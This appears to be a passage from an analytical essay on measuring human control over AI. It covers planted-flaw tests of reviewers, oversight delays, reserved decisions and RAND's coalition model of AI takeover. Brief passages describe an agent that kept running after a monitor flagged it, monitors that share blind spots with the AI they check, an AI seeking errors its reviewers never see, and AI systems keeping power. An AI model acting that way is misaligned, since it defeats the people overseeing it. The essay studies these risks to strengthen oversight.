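An invented example shows what such a test could add. Two housing agencies, Northfield and Southfield, each decide 10,000 applications a year. In both, AI drafts every decision and an officer approves or rejects the draft. In each agency, a tester plants 200 flawed drafts, such as ones that count an applicant's income twice.

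| | Northfield | Southfield |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that AI drafts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Planted flaws that officers catch | 160 of 200 (80%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Genuine flaws, if the AI gets 2% of drafts wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Genuine flaws that reach applicants, at the same catch rates | 40 | 190 |

Any count of AI use would give the same result for both agencies, and both could truthfully report that a person approves every decision. But most of Southfield's officers rubber-stamp the AI system's drafts, so the system effectively decides nearly all of those cases, whether its drafts are good or bad, even though the officers have the same right to refuse as Northfield's officers.

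A small test can reveal a difference this big. Catching 16 of 20 planted flaws would imply a true rate between 58% and 92%, while catching one would imply a rate between 1% and 24% (95% confidence intervals). A tester would need many more planted flaws to tell 80% from 70%.

The tester should also record how often officers reject sound drafts, because an officer who rejected four out of five drafts at random would catch about 80% of the flaws without understanding any of them.

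Now suppose both agencies add an AI checker that stops 90% of flaws before an officer sees them. Only 2% of flaws would get through in Northfield and 9.5% in Southfield. Southfield's combined result would look respectable, even though its officers were no better than before. If the checker and the AI that writes the drafts turned out to share a blind spot, Southfield's officers would catch only one in twenty of the resulting flaws. An agency should therefore publish its officers' catch rate separately from the combined one. In AI companies, safety reviewers mostly see what the monitors flag, so a flaw the monitors miss may never reach a reviewer.

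A catch rate differs slightly from *E* in Aghion and Tirole's model, which is the probability that an official knows the best option. Spotting a bad draft is usually easier than knowing which draft would have been best. An official could reject every faulty proposal and still never think of an option the AI left out. A tester could also check for this weakness by removing an obvious option from a set of proposals and recording whether anyone asks for it.

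### Delays, reserved decisions and computing power

Catching a flaw does little good if nobody acts on it, so Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the time from an agent's action to the remedy in three parts: how long a monitor takes to flag the action, how long a person then takes to look at it, and how long that person takes to deal with it. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

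Long delays can also mean reviewers have too much to do. If an incident at Anthropic produced 5,000 flags and its staff kept reading about 50 transcripts a week, they would need 100 weeks to clear the backlog. They could presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody outside the company knows how much faster. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a sudden rise in delays as a warning that they may need to step in.

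The next proposal is for a company to list the decisions it reserves for people, which might include starting a large training run, releasing a model or relaxing the oversight of agents. The company would also disclose every case where an agent made one of these decisions anyway. The list alone records only formal authority. To test whether people use that authority, Pistillo and colleagues would plant bad proposals for the reserved decisions and count how many of them people reject.

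That would be harder than testing housing officers because these decisions are rare. If executives faced five bad proposals and rejected four, their true rejection rate could be anywhere from 38% to 96%. Inventing a whole model release without anyone noticing would also be difficult. A tester might do better to change one important result in the summary of a real release, see whether anyone checks it against the original data, and correct it before the decision takes effect.

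The last of these measures is how much computing power agents may use for experiments without asking anyone. Pistillo and colleagues recommend tracking it alongside how independently agents work. An agent that can design and train new models has far more room to pursue a direction of its own than one that can only make existing code run faster. AI research also depends heavily on computing power. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that a leading company staffed by the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the computing power, would probably make less progress than today's companies.

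They also want companies to report AI's role in each kind of task, and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task, since a company-wide average could hide one. The average would be the same whether AI led a quarter of the work in every project or all the work in a quarter of the projects, but in the second case those projects could be running with hardly any human direction.

### Objections to planted flaws

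Reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how much people catch in practice. That weakens a good result more than a bad one. If Southfield's officers catch 5% when they are being extra careful, they are unlikely to catch more on an ordinary day, but Northfield's 80% might be 60% in ordinary work.

Mixing planted flaws into ordinary work throughout the year, as the airport tests do, should reduce this effect. Some of it would remain, because planting flaws also makes them more common. Northfield's officers would see about twice as many bad drafts during the test, which may keep them alert. This would make the measurement slightly less accurate but might help the agency.

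A single good result also goes out of date. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes research suggesting that people who adapt to highly automated work gradually get worse at detecting errors. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that better AI can make this worse, because reviewers do less of the work themselves and know it less well. Repeated tests could show whether that is happening and replace some of the assumptions in Sahoo's model with measurements. With 200 planted flaws, a loss of 8% a year would be hard to distinguish from chance in the first year, when Northfield's catch rate would fall from 80% to about 74%, but easy to see after four years, when it would be about 57%.

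A reply to the forum post raises a second objection, that planted flaws reveal only the failures somebody expected, and the easiest flaws to plant are those with a clear right answer. A tester could have put the wrong noise limit into Kingsland's ordinance, but might not have thought of restricting data centres to a zone the city doesn't have. Collecting flaws from real incidents would help, since testers can now use that mistake to test another council. It would not help much against an AI system that deliberately looked for errors its reviewers had never seen. A high catch rate is therefore evidence that reviewers are paying attention, but it does not show that they would notice every kind of failure.

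The same reply points out that institutions may have reasons not to act on what reviewers find, such as legal liability, or may respond too slowly to a problem they have correctly identified. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives an older example from aviation, where the rules put a named captain in charge of the decision to take off. Before two airliners collided at Tenerife in 1977, one captain did not listen to his co-pilot. A test that ended when the co-pilot spoke up would have been scored as a success. The tester should follow each planted flaw until someone with authority stops it or fails to.

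### Four tests for a measure

These problems suggest four tests for any measure of lost control, including the metrics that the research organisation RAND has proposed.

1. **It should separate helpful delegation from harmful delegation.** Adoption rates fail because they would be identical for Northfield and Southfield. Sharma and colleagues' ratings do better, but only for individual users. Catch rates distinguish between institutions whose staff can still correct an AI system and those whose staff cannot, though they don't show whether the system's goals are worth pursuing.

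2. **It should warn people early enough to take the work back.** In Sahoo's model, official procedures continue while the ability to challenge AI decisions disappears, so a visible failure might come too late. A falling catch rate could reveal the loss sooner. So could the removal of a decision from a company's reserved list. AI use also rises early, but it rises whether or not people are losing control.

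3. **It should allow comparisons across institutions.** An 80% catch rate on obvious flaws may be worse than 40% on subtle ones. Housing agencies could share a common set of flawed drafts, but a comparison between a housing agency and an AI company would still be rough. Computing power is a useful measure mainly for AI companies. For a city, the nearest equivalent might be how much money an agent can commit without a signature.

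4. **It should be hard to game.** A company could shorten its delays by letting agents close flags themselves, so Pistillo and colleagues want it to report those flags separately. It could also publish a long list of reserved decisions and approve everything that agents propose, or warn its reviewers before a test. Outside testers who choose the flaws and the timing would make this harder, but they need access that the company can't withdraw. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, a planned check of how much computing power went to safety dropped out partway through.

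## Decisive coalitions: RAND's model of lost human agency

Planting flaws in proposals can test whether officials stop bad ones, but not whether they could adopt a good one without an AI system's agreement. RAND's metrics address whose agreement a decision needs. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) draws on social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. It treats collective decisions as votes and tracks which groups can win them.

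### Coalitions, metrics and pathways

A decisive coalition is a group whose members, if they agree, determine the outcome regardless of what everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a committee of five that votes by majority, any group of three or more is decisive, but only the groups of three are minimal, because a larger group could lose a member and still have a majority.

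Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions describes which groups can decide. Minimal coalition size is the number of members such a group needs, and composition is how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux also describe three pathways by which AI could change these metrics.

| Pathway | What happens | On a committee of five |
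|---|---|---|
| Human disenfranchisement | Fewer people take part in decisions | Two people leave without replacement, so any two of the other three can decide |
| AI enfranchisement | AI systems join the deciding group | AI systems take two of the seats |
| AI agenda control | AI systems shape which options reach people | An AI filter determines which proposals the five can vote on |

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called agenda control the subtlest of these, because people never learn about the options the AI system leaves out.

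If the erosion continues, the model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux want institutions to track how far they are from that point.

### A committee of five

The following example is invented and does not come from RAND. A committee has five seats and decides by majority, so it always has ten minimal coalitions of three. AI systems take over the seats one at a time.

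| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Each added AI member raises the AI systems' share of the seats by 20 percentage points, but people's ability to act on their own falls unevenly. The first AI member removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. With two AI members, people still hold most of the seats, but they can decide without an AI vote only if all three agree. With three, the AI systems can adopt anything they agree on, and people can no longer adopt anything by themselves.

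Formal votes for AI systems are still mostly hypothetical, and Albania's constitution seems to rule them out in the country's cabinet. An AI system that filters proposals before a vote is more realistic. If the committee still has five people but can vote only on proposals the AI system passes, a proposal needs the filter and at least three people. The filter is in effect a sixth member with a veto. There are again ten minimal coalitions, each made up of the filter and three people.

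RAND's metrics can give a misleading picture of this arrangement. Minimal coalition size rises from three to four only because the filter is added, though a rise would normally mean that more people have to consent. With the filter, even five people who agree cannot decide on their own, whereas three can on the committee with two AI members. Yet the average minimal coalition is 75% human with the filter and 60% human on that committee, which makes the filter look like the milder change. An auditor would have to check separately whether any all-human coalition can still decide.

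### The Banzhaf index

The filter scores higher on the Banzhaf index, a common measure of voting power, than its one place in six suggests. The British scientist Lionel Penrose invented the index in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 to criticise the county board in Nassau, New York. As Banzhaf understood the board's rules, three members who together held five of the 30 votes could never change a result, so they had no voting power.

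A member has one swing for each decisive coalition that would lose without them, including coalitions that are larger than necessary. Their index is their share of all members' swings.

For the committee with the filter, the count goes as follows:

| People who join the filter | Coalitions | The filter's swings | People's swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Four | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Five | 1 | 1 | 0 |
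| Total | 16 | 16 | 30 |

When exactly three people agree, the coalition needs all of them, so each has a swing. When four or five agree, it can lose any one of them and still win, so none of them has a swing. The coalition always needs the filter, which therefore has 16 of the 46 swings, or about 35%. Each person has six, or about 13%, down from 20% without the filter.

These shares understate what people lose, because shares always add up to 100%. If every member, including the filter, decides by tossing a coin, adding the filter halves each person's chance of settling the result. Without the filter, the other four members can vote in 16 ways, and a person's vote settles the result in six of them, or 37.5%. The filter doubles the number of ways to 32, but a person's vote still settles the result in only six, or about 19%.

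The index is also hard to use for comparing different kinds of power. Two ordinary AI members with 20% each would have 40% between them, more than the filter, but three people could outvote them. The filter can't adopt anything by itself, but it can block everything.

### Choosing the order of votes

An AI system can also control an agenda without blocking anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains the underlying problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Imagine that three councillors must choose between a park, a school and a clinic for an empty site:

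- Ann prefers the park, then the school, then the clinic.
- Ben prefers the school, then the clinic, then the park.
- Cara prefers the clinic, then the park, then the school.

Two of the three prefer the park to the school, two prefer the school to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the park. The majority's preferences go round in a circle. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines the result:

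| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park or school | Park | Park or clinic | Clinic |
| School or clinic | School | School or park | Park |
| Clinic or park | Clinic | Clinic or school | School |

An AI assistant that schedules the votes and can predict the councillors' preferences could therefore determine the result. Every option would still reach the council, and any two councillors could still win any vote. There would be three minimal coalitions, all human, whatever the assistant did, so counting them would not reveal its influence.

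The councillors could resist if they noticed. Ann likes the clinic least. If the first vote is between the park and the school, she could vote for the school, which would then beat the clinic. But she would need to know how the others would vote, and she might be relying on the same assistant to find out. This kind of control also works only when preferences form a circle. If most councillors preferred the park to both other options, the order of votes would not matter.

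### Who counts as a decider

The coalition model needs a list of members and a rule for combining their votes. A parliament has both, but on X nobody votes on the order of the feed. An auditor would have to decide whether the millions of users whose clicks trained the ranking model count as members, and any answer would be somewhat arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow's framework, on which much of social choice theory rests, fixes both the people and the alternatives in advance. A filter fits fairly easily as a member with a veto, but a drafter is harder to fit because much of its power comes from choosing what the alternative will be, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

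Even where the membership is clear, a count of coalitions treats someone who approves everything as a full decision-maker. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that this matters in American immigration enforcement. Froude says the Department of Homeland Security avoids classing its AI tools, which include an app that maps potential targets for deportation, as high-risk by pointing out that a person reviews their output, and considers this defence fallacious. If such a tool's proposals need an officer's approval to take effect, the officer and the tool form the only minimal coalition. That coalition is half human however long the officer spends on each case.

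The five-person committee shows how large the error can be. If two members always vote as the same AI adviser recommends, all ten minimal coalitions are still formally human, but the adviser controls a block of two votes. The block has a swing in the six coalitions where one or two of the three independent members join it. Each independent member has only two swings, one alongside the block and one alongside the other two independents. The adviser therefore has six of the 12 swings, or 50%, without holding a seat. If a third member starts to follow it, the adviser decides every vote, and the committee has reached RAND's end state even though all five members are still human.

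To detect that, an auditor needs evidence of how members behave. Boudreaux suggests looking at how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. Tests with deliberately flawed recommendations would help the auditor interpret a low override rate.

Counting AI systems as separate members can be just as misleading. Three AI members that run on the same model and always agree amount to one decision-maker. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) predicts that a few companies and models will dominate, at least at first, so a handful of systems could in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. Shared models are harder to notice across institutions. If a thousand town councils each gave one seat in five to the same model, an audit of any one council would find a small AI minority but would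 not show that the same model was voting in all of them.

The coalition count also leaves out how much each decision matters. A city might make 999 decisions about parking permits through all-human committees and one about its police force through an AI system. By a simple count, people would control 99.9% of its decisions. Moon and Boudreaux sensibly direct their recommendations on human participation to high-stakes areas, but someone has to judge which areas those are, because they can't be identified from the number and make-up of the coalitions.

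### The end state and human dictators

A country with an absolute monarch already meets the formal description of the end state, because the monarch decides everything and so is a minimal coalition of one. In Arrow's theorem, a "dictator" is someone whose strict preferences the group's decisions always follow, and the dictator need not be a machine.

A jury that must be unanimous also meets the description, since its only minimal coalition is all 12 jurors, but few people would call that a loss of human agency. A single minimal coalition is alarming only if it is small, leaves out most of the people its decisions affect, or consists of AI systems. RAND's other metrics are therefore needed to interpret the end state.

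The forum essay *human empowerment in an ai society* separates several kinds of disempowerment that the end state combines or misses. Power can concentrate in a few people, as in an authoritarian regime. Human influence in general can fade, including the influence of culture and ideas. Everyone can also lose at once in a situation nobody wanted, such as an endless arms race. A coalition's composition distinguishes a human dictator from an AI one, but RAND's metrics wouldn't capture the arms race, because each government could keep its all-human coalitions and still be unable to stop.

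Composition also depends on who controls the AI systems. If the chair of the five-person committee writes the filter's instructions and the filter follows them faithfully, the two act as one. Together they have 11 of the 23 swings, or about 48%, and nothing passes without the chair's approval. An auditor who recorded the filter as an AI member would credit AI with power that belongs to the chair.

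### Why the end state could last

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from the end state. The AI systems would be in control, so they would have to agree to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI systems from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated.

Another result in social choice theory supports the first reason. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) studies societies whose members care only about their own power and can vote to change their voting rule. It calls a rule stable if no minimal coalition able to change it would benefit from doing so. A coalition benefits if at least one member gains power and none loses any. Any rule with a single minimal coalition is stable, because its members already have all the power and one can gain more only at another's expense. In this model, any rule that gives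 nobody a veto is unstable, such as a constitution that requires a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two-thirds for amendments.

In such a society, power can concentrate without any AI system pushing for it. Suppose the committee with the filter can change its rules the same way it makes other decisions. The filter and three of the people could exclude the other two, then require the filter's approval and two of the three remaining votes. The filter's share of the swings would rise from 35% to 40%, and each remaining person's share would rise from 13% to 20%. Three people who wanted more power would therefore have a reason to help the filter gain power too.

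Real people and institutions are not that single-minded. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* notes that most constitutions change fairly little, and credits political parties with making them more stable than the theory would otherwise predict. AI systems might not want power either. One that reliably stepped down when people asked would make the end state reversible under any voting rule. The stability result therefore applies only to AI systems that prefer to keep their power, or whose owners prefer that they keep it.

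### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on how much legitimacy and reversibility each area needs. They also propose that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treat the make-up of coalitions as a dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

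A rule that every decisive coalition must include a person would forbid the committee with three AI members, because those three could decide alone. It would allow the filter, because every decisive coalition there includes at least three people. To forbid the filter, the rule would also have to require that people can decide without any AI system. The committee with two AI members would barely meet both conditions.

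A small change would make the filter acceptable under both. If any four of the five people could override it, a proposal would pass with the support of any four of the six members. The filter would then have ten of the 60 swings, or one-sixth, the same as each person. To use the override, the committee would also need a list of the proposals the filter had rejected.

People would need time to read that list, and some institutions are short of staff. In October 2026 an information technology official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). A department in that position could meet a participation threshold by giving one person thousands of approvals a day, which that person would then rubber-stamp. Reserving fewer decisions for people, with enough staff to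 consider each one properly, would probably protect their influence better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly allows that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every component.

### Testing whether people could take decisions back

RAND also recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. To do so, they would need to keep the expertise, the institutional knowledge and the means of deliberating together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents people's influence at a given time as a number from 0 to 1, and uses a separate number for the probability that they keep or regain it. RAND's coalition metrics mainly describe influence at a given time. If a town gave all its planning decisions to an AI system for a year but made sure its planners kept their skills, people would have little influence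 over planning that year but a good chance of regaining it.

Part of the assessment is legal. On the committee with two AI members, the three people can pass any ordinary decision if they agree. But if changing the membership takes four votes out of five, they can't remove the AI members unless an AI member votes with them. People would have lost the power to reverse the arrangement despite holding a majority. An organisation should work out which coalitions can change its rules, as well as which can make everyday decisions, preferably before it gives an AI system a vote.

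The practical part requires a drill. Southfield, the invented housing agency whose officers caught 5% of planted flaws, handles about 200 applications a week. It could turn off its AI system for a week, with a backup ready for urgent cases, and have experts check the officers' decisions. If the officers handled 40 applications properly, the agency would need about five times as many trained officers to do without the system. Repeating the drill each year would show whether that number was growing.

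Moon and Boudreaux also want evaluations of new AI models to cover effects on human decision-making as well as capabilities and safety. In June 2026 Boudreaux said that RAND was developing "agency audits" for this purpose. To measure how much influence people would lose, auditors would have to examine the institutions that use a model as well as the model itself, because the same model could be a drafting aid on one committee and a filter with a veto on another. They would also have to repeat the audit as those institutions changed their rules or staff.
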